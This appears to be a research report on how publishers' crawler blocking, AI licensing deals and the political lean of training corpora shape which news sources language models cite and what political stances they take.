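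A developer can choose to remove such pages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. They ranked sites by the amount of text they supplied, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and collected their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site's file disallowed any AI crawler on their list, they removed the site's pages from every crawl from 2013 to 2024. They kept sites whose files they couldn't get.

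This reduced their English data by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and their data in other languages by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. The English percentage matches that of Fan and colleagues but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two teams share members and used the same list of crawlers.

The Apertus team honoured opt-outs retroactively, and its model was still among the best fully open models when it came out in 2025. However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't also train the larger, 70-billion-parameter version on the unfiltered data, so their results can't show how much the missing text would have improved it.

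Retroactive filtering also removes more documents than future crawls would lose. Of the roughly 2.2 million removed English documents the team counted, about 64% came from sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The rest came from sites that blocked some other AI crawler, and Common Crawl can still archive new pages from many of those sites. In the other languages, only about half of the removed documents came from sites that blocked Common Crawl.

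Applying outlets' current opt-outs to old crawls reduces viewpoint diversity in a way that token counts don't show. Accurate and politically moderate outlets opt out most often, so removing their older text extends the skew back to years when nearly every outlet was open to crawlers. A developer who ignores later opt-outs gets a more balanced picture of 2015, but does so by using text that its owners no longer want used.

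### What keeps withheld text in use

Common Crawl won't delete old pages from its published files. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote that the files can't be edited without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Anyone who has or downloads an old file can still read the pages.

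*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed at the end of that year, the newspaper said Common Crawl contained at least 16 million records from its websites. *The Atlantic* later found many of the articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Tobitt reports that a single entry from the News/Media Alliance in Common Crawl's opt-out registry covers more than 900 news websites, but being listed there doesn't mean their older pages have been removed.

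Opt-outs affect recent news more than older news, because corpora can still include articles collected before a block. Suppose a newspaper published the same amount of text each year from 2013 to 2024 and blocked all crawlers at the start of 2024. A corpus with everything published before the block would lack only a twelfth of the newspaper's text, but it would lack all the text from 2024. It would include the paper's coverage of the 2016 US election but nothing the paper published in 2024 about that year's election. An average over all years would hide this gap, which grows each year the block stays in place.

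Private crawls may fill some of the gap left by opt-outs. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports on a legal dispute in which *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a web browser and runs a search engine, of scraping their news and selling it to leading AI companies as training data. If the allegation is true, blocking the AI companies' own crawlers wouldn't have stopped those companies from getting the articles.

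Licences fill another part of the gap, but only for companies that pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *Bild*, *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and several other newspapers let in OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies' crawlers, which the researchers attribute to licensing deals. FineWeb contains roughly what a developer can get without such deals, so the changes measured in it are a better guide to the training data of open models, and of companies that buy little news, than to OpenAI's.

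## Whom do AI companies pay, and what does payment change?

AI companies mostly pay large publishers in the US and Western Europe. Newer contracts are more likely to cover the use of articles in chatbots' answers than in training. Licensed outlets often appear in those answers, but so do outlets with no known deal. Nobody seems to have published a study of how licensed text changes a trained model.

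### Who has signed

Counts of public deals range from about 40 to about 100 because trackers include different kinds of deals. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 publisher deals on 26 November 2026. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) listed 91 in June, 48 of them for news and the rest for music, images and other material. Its author, Rob Kelly, repeats a colleague's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that's right, public deals are a small share of the total and may not be typical.

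The table below counts the publishers in Press Gazette's list, which runs to the end of May 2026, and adds two deals from November. It leaves out photo agencies and may miss deals from the summer.

| AI company | Publishers with a named deal | What the deals cover |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | About 20 | Answers, often for a share of advertising revenue |
| OpenAI | 17 | Training and answers in several early deals. Later announcements mostly mention answers |
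| Meta | 10 | Mostly answers, though descriptions vary |
| Microsoft | 7 | Mostly answers in its Copilot assistant |
| Amazon | 4 | Shopping advice, Alexa's answers and some training |
| Google | 4 | Live information for Gemini |
| Anthropic | 1 | Election-night polling data |
| Mistral | 1 | News agency stories for its assistant |

Ten of OpenAI's 17 partners have their headquarters in the US, three in Britain, and one each in France, Spain, Germany and Norway. Indian publishers complained in court in January 2025 that OpenAI had signed deals elsewhere but none in India. Google has partners in a wider range of countries if its AI pilot with news publishers counts, since that includes *The Times of India*, Indonesia's *Kompas* and Argentina's Infobae. But Press Gazette says the pilot agreements aren't licensing deals.

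The payments are very unequal. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and its contract with Meta up to $50 million a year. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year, and the publisher Future told investors that its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". Several dozen publishers had deals with OpenAI or Perplexity by May 2025, but most publishers get nothing, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that most news organisations were "stuck watching from the sidelines".

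### Review sites and magazines

People Inc., Hearst, Future and Condé Nast, the big review publishers that led Allsopp's count of product searches, all have deals with OpenAI. People Inc.'s contract lets OpenAI use its content for training as well as in answers. A vacuum cleaner review on The Spruce, a People Inc. site, can therefore reach ChatGPT under contract, even though the site blocks most other bots.

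People Inc. also sells to Microsoft, which pays per use, and to Meta. Its chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, called the Meta contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Davies (2026) in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. The company earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" sources in the third quarter of 2026, and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Condé Nast has signed with OpenAI, Amazon and now Meta.

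Some of these buyers also want to help people shop. Amazon uses text from Condé Nast and Hearst in Rufus, an assistant that recommends products in its shopping app. Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain in November 2026 with retail partners including Marks & Spencer. A publishing consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product journalism could support Meta's shopping features. An assistant that draws on independent reviews could give better advice than one that relies on manufacturers' descriptions. But the company that runs it may also profit from the sale, and nobody seems to have checked whether the assistant's recommendations match the reviewers' verdicts.

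Ziff Davis, by contrast, sued OpenAI in April 2025. Some smaller review outlets are in Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme, including the camera site DPReview and the product magazine Gear Patrol.

### Is training fading from the deals?

Training is becoming less central to the deals, but some still cover it. These examples are from Press Gazette, except the last, from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

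| Date | Deal | Training? | Answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | Yes, with an archive from 1985 | Not announced |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Yes | Yes, including paywalled articles |
| March 2024 | *Le Monde* and OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | *The Washington Post* and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Yes |
| May 2025 | *Le Monde* and Perplexity | No | Yes |
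| May 2025 | *The New York Times* and Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| March 2026 | News Corp and Meta | Unclear, but includes archives | Yes |
| November 2026 | Associated Press and Anthropic | Not mentioned | Yes, for polling data |

In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that only 40% to 50% of deals now emphasize it. By his count, deals for live access or attribution rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025, and he projected that they would make up 34 of 36 deals in 2026. The categories overlap, so many of the new contracts probably cover both training and live access or attribution.

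Announcements are often too vague to show whether a deal covers training. OpenAI may display News Corp's articles and use them "to enhance its products", according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), which could include training. Descriptions of Meta's deals from December 2025 differ. Davies writes that Meta would incorporate the articles into its language model, Llama, while Press Gazette describes real-time content for Meta's assistant.

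Copyright law gives AI companies more reason to pay for using articles in answers than for training on them. The US Department of Justice has told the court in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI that training is fair use, which requires no permission. But it conceded that an output that reconstructs an original work might not qualify, as Pachal (2026) reports in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*. A company that expects to train for free has little reason to buy training rights, but it still needs current articles for its answers.

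Media executives said in August 2026 that Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' work and had no plans to license it. The company then bought Associated Press polling data for November's midterm elections. Ehsan notes that the report of the deal doesn't mention the agency's archive.

The market may also be slowing. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that one publishing executive recently said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Kelly's total still rose from 91 to 99 deals between June and September, though he may have added some older ones.

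### Why licensing could favour large owners

Negotiating a contract can cost about as much for one newspaper as for two hundred. Suppose each negotiation costs an AI company $100,000 in staff and legal fees, and a local paper's articles are worth $5,000 to it. Signing an independent paper would lose money, but signing a chain of 200 papers would bring in articles worth $1 million for the same $100,000. The company could therefore sign chains and pass over independent papers without preferring chains or their politics.

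Some contracts cover many titles at once. News Corp's contract with OpenAI names 15 in three countries, and Hearst's covers more than 20 magazines and 40 newspapers. Gannett's contract with Perplexity covers *USA Today* and more than 200 local news brands. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, counted 704 news brands in 100 deals. If a Gannett paper and an independent rival both cover the council's housing vote, Perplexity has a contract for only the Gannett report.

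Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers have the hardest time. Large publishers have lawyers, and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them. Mid-sized publishers lack the legal resources and have less to gain from exposure. But size doesn't guarantee a deal. Seventeen newspapers that Alden Global Capital owns or manages are suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Selective access

A publisher that licenses its text to an AI company can admit that company's crawlers and block the rest, as *The Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* have done for OpenAI. People Inc. now admits only 38 bots, according to Pachal. Selective access can widen the range of text available to one AI company while narrowing it for others, especially universities and small developers that can't afford licences.

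Payment can have different effects even when two companies pay the same publisher. *Le Monde* allows OpenAI to train on its articles, but its contract with Perplexity covers only their use in answers. Its reporting could therefore influence how OpenAI's models write in general, but under the contract it can influence Perplexity's product only when the system retrieves an article.

Few of these arrangements seem to be exclusive. The Associated Press has sold to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Condé Nast to three companies. Companies that publishers refuse may still be able to buy the text elsewhere. Pachal reports that data brokers such as Exa crawl websites and resell the contents, and that Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. Access is therefore probably less selective than publishers' block lists suggest.

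### Can smaller publishers get paid too?

*The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 others joined in October, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. SPUR wants common standards for licences, which could reduce negotiation costs for everyone. But its best-known members are large organisations that already have lawyers, and common standards wouldn't oblige anyone to buy a licence.

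Bargaining as a group does not guarantee publishers a deal. In Denmark, the publishers' body DPCMO tried to negotiate with OpenAI for the country's media, but says OpenAI refused to talk seriously or meet a government-appointed mediator. DPCMO took OpenAI to court in February 2026.

Publishers can also sell access to their articles through marketplaces. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine on licensed articles, promises publishers half the revenue and had signed up more than 500 publications by June 2025. As far as Kelly knows, it hadn't paid its publishers by September 2026. TollBit, which lets sites charge bots for access, says more than 7,000 sites have installed its technology. Microsoft and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare are trying systems that pay publishers when an article contributes to an answer.

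Paying by use removes most of the negotiation, but it could still leave small publishers with little. Pachal cites research by the marketing software company AirOps, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves end up in its answers. If a system retrieves a small paper's report on the local council but credits a national newspaper, the small paper may earn nothing.

Licence money can also pay for new reporting. Axios used funding from OpenAI to open four more local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. This adds local coverage for readers and perhaps for future models, but it expands one company rather than adding a new owner.

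### Do the deals favour left-leaning outlets?

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, complained to the Trump administration in August 2025 that AI companies were paying mostly left-leaning outlets. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the contracts were anti-competitive, and asked the White House budget office whether they broke an executive order on ideological neutrality in AI.

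The MRC used ratings from AllSides, which classifies outlets by political lean, to assess the publishers in 97 agreements with five AI companies. AllSides had rated only 39 of them. Of those 39, 59% leaned left and 5% leaned right, according to *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025), an article on the MRC's own site, NewsBusters.

The article's numbers don't add up. It lists 21 left-leaning outlets, 14 in the centre and two on the right, which makes 37 rather than 39. The left's share would also be 54% (21 of 39), which doesn't match the published percentage. The 21 may be an error, since 23 would fix both the total and the percentage. NewsBusters also names Fox News as an OpenAI partner, but Press Gazette lists no such deal.

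Even with these errors, the left probably had more contracts than the right in August 2025. The gap has since narrowed. Three of Meta's seven deals that December were with conservative media: Fox, *The Daily Caller* and *The Washington Examiner*. Adding all seven to the MRC's 39 would raise the right's share from 5% to 11%. Left-leaning outlets would still outnumber right-leaning ones by at least four to one.

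Counting contracts also leaves out how much each one is worth. News Corp, which the MRC itself calls right-leaning, has the largest reported deal with a publisher, covering titles from the *New York Post* to *The Australian*. The deals might not lean left at all if weighted by money, but too few of the sums are public to tell.

AI companies don't need to buy text they can collect for free, and right-leaning outlets rarely block their crawlers. The companies may therefore be paying partly to get text that left-leaning and centrist outlets have withheld. If so, a company's list of paid outlets would lean left even if its whole collection of text did not.

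Testing for political favouritism would mean comparing similar outlets that wanted deals to see which ones got them. The MRC didn't do this, and its figures also combine contracts for training with contracts for using content in answers. *The Washington Post*'s announced terms, for example, mention summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT but not training.

### Do licensed outlets appear more often in answers?

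The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, asked four AI products 100 news questions in October and November 2025. Another AI model wrote the questions, so they may differ from those people ask. The IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news, but its results give little support to the idea that payment decides which publishers appear in the answers.

The shares in the table below are of each product's links to news publishers and come from *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026). The last column is based on Press Gazette's list.

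| Product | Top news source | Share of news links | Known AI deal at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | Yes |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | No |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | No |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | No |

*The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, possibly because of its contract with OpenAI. But it had an even larger share of the links in Gemini before Google announced an AI partnership with it. *The Guardian* also has no paywall, so AI products can access it easily. *The Independent* had no listed OpenAI deal but was ChatGPT's third most-used source, while *The Sun*, which News Corp's contract covers, appeared in only 1% of answers.

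Blocking seems to make a bigger difference than payment. The BBC didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, which it could refuse without affecting its place in Google Search. OpenAI said it was respecting the BBC's choice, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. The BBC was the top source in AI Overviews, which publishers couldn't refuse separately from Search at the time, and in Perplexity, even though it blocked Perplexity's crawlers.

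Another audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), found a similar split. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Most of the models relied on secondary sources for their correct answers. Some of those sources may have repeated the BBC's facts and framing, so an outlet may influence answers that don't cite it.

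IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT rarely used Britain's right-leaning outlets as sources. *The Telegraph* was a source in 4% of answers, GB News in 3% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Anyone who relies on ChatGPT for British politics gets a narrower range of sources as a result, but the audit can't show how much of this is due to licences, blocking, paywalls or the way ChatGPT searches.

AI products may also concentrate attention on fewer outlets. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (Nielsen, 2026) calculates the HHI for the four products from the IPPR's figures. All four were more concentrated than search, social media or direct visits to British news sites had been in 2017. Nielsen warns that the comparison is rough, because the older data mostly track real users and the new data come from test questions. The BBC's share of links in AI Overviews is also close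 to its share of British news traffic in Carragher and Carley's data.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations on fewer outlets than Google's or Perplexity's did. The 20 most-cited news sources accounted for 67.3% of news citations for OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Both OpenAI and Perplexity had signed many licences by then, so the number of deals alone doesn't explain the difference.

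In an Australian study, only about a fifth of Microsoft Copilot's answers to news prompts linked to Australian outlets, and most of the others favoured US or European media, according to Meade (2026) in *Australian journalism 'sidelined' in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*. Microsoft's named news partners are also American or European. This is consistent with licensing affecting citations, but English-language searches may favour large foreign sites even without licensing deals.

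A company can favour its own sites without any licence. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 500 general questions to both search engines. The most common source accounted for 27.1% of references in Baidu's Chinese-language overviews, compared with 6.6% in Google's. Baidu's leading sources included several of its own services.

Their study also shows why citations are a poor measure of viewpoints. The two search engines cited hardly any of the same sites, but their answers were fairly similar in meaning. Most of the questions were about general knowledge, on which different sources should often agree, so the result might differ for political questions. Counting citations also misses sources that a system uses but doesn't credit. Pachal describes a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which found that ChatGPT often uses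 Reddit for background on a topic without citing it.

A German study of more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers found clear differences between the website and the API, the connection that software developers use. Answers from the API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites unless the researchers asked for varied sources, according to The Decoder. An audit through the API may therefore reveal little about what ordinary users see.

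None of these audits isolates the effect of payment. To do that, researchers would need to track an outlet's citations before and after it signs a contract and compare them with those of similar outlets without one.

### How much could licences change training?

There is even less evidence about training, because public corpora don't include licensed feeds and AI companies don't say how they use them. The amount of text gives a rough idea of how much licensing could affect training. The withheld news that Fan and colleagues tested was about 0.02% of their filtered corpus. Licensed archives could be much larger, since the Associated Press archive begins in 1985 and *Time*'s covers 101 years, but even 100 times as much text would equal only about 2% of that corpus.

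A developer could give licensed text more influence by repeating it during training, as the Olmo 3 team did with its highest-scoring web pages. Licences can also supply articles that were never on the open web, including paywalled reporting and stories that predate the web. Even a small amount of this text could add perspectives that are otherwise missing from the training data.

Licences probably matter most for recent events, which old crawls can't cover. If licensed text affects what models learn, the difference between OpenAI's models and those trained only on open data should be greatest on events after 2023.

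## Does the political mix of training text shape a model's opinions?

The political mix of training text probably shapes a model's opinions, but it is unclear by how much. Researchers have moved models to the left or right by training them on extra partisan text, and the stances of open models resemble those in their training data. Post-training also changes models' politics, and in some tests it seems to account for most of their political lean. Nobody seems to have tested whether it matters who owns the outlets the text comes from.

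### Training models on partisan text

The best-known early experiment is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets or Reddit. They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The models generally moved towards the politics of the new text, though most of the shifts were small.

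The quiz is a poor measure of political opinion. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have published little about how they developed it, and that one of its statements is about astrology. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, often changed a model's score significantly whatever the new text was about. Google's Gemma showed such changes in 75% of tasks with the target datasets and the same share with the control datasets. Comparing a model's scores before and after training therefore proves little. Feng's team made a better comparison, between models trained on left-leaning text and models trained on right-leaning text.

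A more recent experiment used larger models and more closely matched text. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Other researchers have found that Grokipedia leans further right. The team drew on 52,304 articles that exist in both encyclopedias, so the subjects were the same.

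The models then debated simulated users for five turns, and other AI models judged whether the debating models accepted the users' arguments. Users with different politics could defend the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning users.

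| Model | After training on Wikipedia | After training on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that political text can change how a model behaves, because the two versions of each model differed only in the encyclopedia they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, since the articles were added after Qwen3's original training and made up all of the new text, whereas news is less than a tenth of an ordinary web corpus. The test also measured how readily the models accepted other people's arguments, which may differ from the positions they take themselves.

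### How much political text do open corpora contain?

The most detailed count comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied the data behind the open model families Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code, mathematics and anything not in English. AI models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" included documents with no political content.

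| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
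| Preference pairs | Preference tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training datasets have the highest ratios mainly because they contain so little right-leaning text. Compared with Dolma 3, the share of right-leaning text in the example answers is about a sixth as large, while the share of left-leaning text is about three fifths as large. Some of the political documents in these datasets aren't what most people would call political argument. Common topics include sustainability and the harm that stereotypes do.

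Two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, labeled the documents. If one model labeled a document left- or right-leaning and the other labeled it neutral, Ceron and colleagues kept the political label. If the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's label. They tested this system on 2,923 articles from large US news outlets that human annotators had already rated.

| Human rating | Share of these articles that the system found | Share of the system's labels that were correct |
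|---|---|---|
| Left | 59% | 83% |
| Neutral | 86% | 65% |
| Right | 75% | 80% |

The system missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher than the published ones.

False alarms are harder to assess. Only 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with about 94% of Dolma 3, so even a low error rate on neutral pages could account for a large share of its political labels. If the system wrongly gave 2% of Dolma 3's neutral pages a political label, about a third of its political labels would be wrong. A second test, on 145 web documents, gave better results but included no neutral documents, so it couldn't detect false alarms. Those in the news test were split fairly evenly, with roughly 140 labelled left and 120 labelled right. Errors split this way would make a left-leaning corpus look more balanced than it is.

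Ceron and colleagues also checked the result by counting documents from 94 popular US news outlets. Depending on the corpus, 80% to 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. But this check adds little, because they had classified 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left's share would have been 79%. They also had no category for centrist outlets, and they counted only documents that the AI models had already labelled as political.

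*From Data to Model in Bias* (Jaebeom You and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 contested topics in C4, the older Google corpus. The team found that the text leaned strongly left on social and cultural topics such as abortion and LGBTQ rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. Ceron's team, by contrast, found that documents opposing free-market policies clearly outnumbered those supporting them, by 1,153 to 397 in RefinedWeb. The two teams used different topics and different AI annotators, so the disagreement could come from the text or from what each team counted as left or right.

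### Do the corpora lean left or right?

A February 2026 report seems to contradict these findings. It came from PSG Consulting, a US political consultancy, and Innovating for the Public Good, which has the same founder. PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) announced that blocking had skewed the open web text available for training towards conservative and less accurate material.

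For the research behind the report, Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, measured how accessible 153 US news and political outlets were to 27 AI crawlers. Centre-left outlets were less than 40% accessible and far-right sites nearly 80%. These percentages seem to be shares of the 4,131 possible pairings of an outlet with a crawler, although the announcement describes them as shares of "data". They don't show how many articles each outlet publishes or how many reached a training corpus.

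Both findings can therefore be true. Suppose centre-left outlets publish 1,000 articles and far-right outlets publish 200, and crawlers can collect 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. The corpus gets 400 centre-left articles and 160 far-right ones. Blocking has cut the ratio of centre-left to far-right articles from 5:1 to 2.5:1, so the corpus has moved to the right but still leans left.

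Ceron's figures mostly describe text from before the wave of blocking that PSG Consulting is worried about. The Pile dates from 2020 and RefinedWeb from June 2023, both before OpenAI announced GPTBot, and Dolma 3 includes many older crawls. The shift to the right would show up mainly in newer crawls.

Each side of the political argument can point to a different count:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
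|---|---|---|
| PSG Consulting | Crawler access at 153 US outlets | Conservative and far-right outlets are more open |
| NewsBusters | Publishers with AI contracts | More left-leaning publishers |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Text from hyperpartisan news outlets in FineWeb, 2025 | Slightly more from the right |
| Ceron and colleagues | Political documents of all kinds in four pretraining corpora | More left-leaning documents |

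Only the last two rows measure what is in a corpus. Their figures differ partly because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only hyperpartisan news outlets, while Ceron's team also counted documents from blogs, campaign groups and moderate newspapers. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* cites the PSG report as showing that models are "disproportionately trained" on right-leaning and inaccurate sources, but figures on crawler access can't show what models were trained on.

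### Do models agree with their training data?

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified each political document as supporting or opposing a policy. The stance of a corpus is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. For tougher law and order, 705 documents were in favour and 919 were against, which gives −0.13.

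The team measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which match people with the parties they agree with. It asked about each statement 2,160 times, or 30 times for each combination of six versions of the statement and 12 sets of instructions. Scores ranged from −1 for a model that always opposed a policy to 1 for one that always supported it.

The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. Five of the seven correlations came from versions of Olmo 3 and ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Falcon 2's was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, but Pythia gave many invalid answers and its result wasn't statistically significant. If each model family counts once, the average falls to 0.82.

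The models tend to favour the same policies as their training data, but the correlation can't show that the data caused this, mainly because the corpora are so alike. The stances in RefinedWeb and The Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Falcon 2's stances must therefore have a correlation of between about 0.84 and 0.91 with The Pile, which is about as close as their match with its own corpus, although Falcon 2 didn't train on The Pile. To show that models' stances come from their training data, researchers would need corpora whose stances differ.

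The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Correlation also doesn't measure how far a model leans overall. If a corpus scored −0.2, 0 and 0.2 on three issues and a model scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation would be 1, even though the corpus would be balanced on average and the model would lean heavily to one side.

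*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with more issues. The researchers used keywords to search five corpora for documents relevant to 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo 3's corpus. They had an AI model score each document's support for the court's decision, and they asked eight language models about the same cases.

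The answers of two early versions of Olmo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training data. They matched Dolma significantly more closely than they matched the American public, or Democrats or Republicans separately. Dolma therefore seems to predict these models' answers better than public opinion does, though a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

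The results for other models were mixed. Meta's Llama 3 70B didn't match a corpus like its training data significantly more closely than it matched Democratic voters. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant match with the corpora closest to its training data. GPT-4o matched three of the public corpora well, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. The match may just be another sign that large collections of web text resemble each other.

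### Does the lean come from pretraining or post-training?

Post-training is the main rival explanation, because developers choose its data and goals deliberately. Base models, which haven't been through post-training, can help separate its effects from those of pretraining. Olmo 3's base model already had stances in the same direction as the later versions, although they were weaker and two of the eight weren't statistically significant. Falcon 2 showed much the same pattern. At least part of the lean in these models must therefore come from pretraining.

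Other researchers have found base models near the political centre. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave questions from a large US voter survey to three models before and after post-training. All three moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points and ended up close to strong Democrats, on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that pretraining data aren't the main source of the lean. Using World Values Survey questions, Faulborn and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, leaned further left than those without.

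These results can be reconciled. A base model can score near the centre overall because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, and the three base models in Aldahoul's study gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Post-training could also strengthen weak stances without changing their direction. Suppose a base model scores 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues, and post-training quadruples these scores to 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. Ceron's method would give both versions the same correlation with the training data, while a measure of overall lean would show a large shift.

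In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to complete 84 sentences before and after post-training. The base model expressed views typical of both parties, calling Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, a disaster in one completion and abortion access a right in another. After post-training, the model answered political prompts with balanced summaries.

Tam also looked inside the model for a pattern of activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Post-training had greatly reduced how much this pattern varied between prompts, but hadn't removed it. She suggests that cues about a user's party could bring partisan answers back. If so, a media owner's slant could disappear from a chatbot's ordinary answers but return for some users. However, Tam studied only one small model, and she measured the base model on a scale derived from the post-trained model.

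Her results also raise doubts about the size of the left lean in other studies. A survey question that allows only "support" or "oppose" rules out a balanced answer, so the lean may partly reflect how a model answers when it has to choose. Aldahoul's team used such questions and got similar answers with several wordings, but every wording asked the model to take a side.

Post-training can produce a political lean even without political examples. For preference tuning, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) removed the political examples they could find from their data, then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. In 11 of 12 cases, the reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The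 gap was widest on subjects such as climate and labour unions, and reversed on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. The reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, so they may have already learned which political views tend to appear alongside scientific language. In that case, pretraining and post-training would both have contributed, with post-training bringing out an association the models learned in pretraining.

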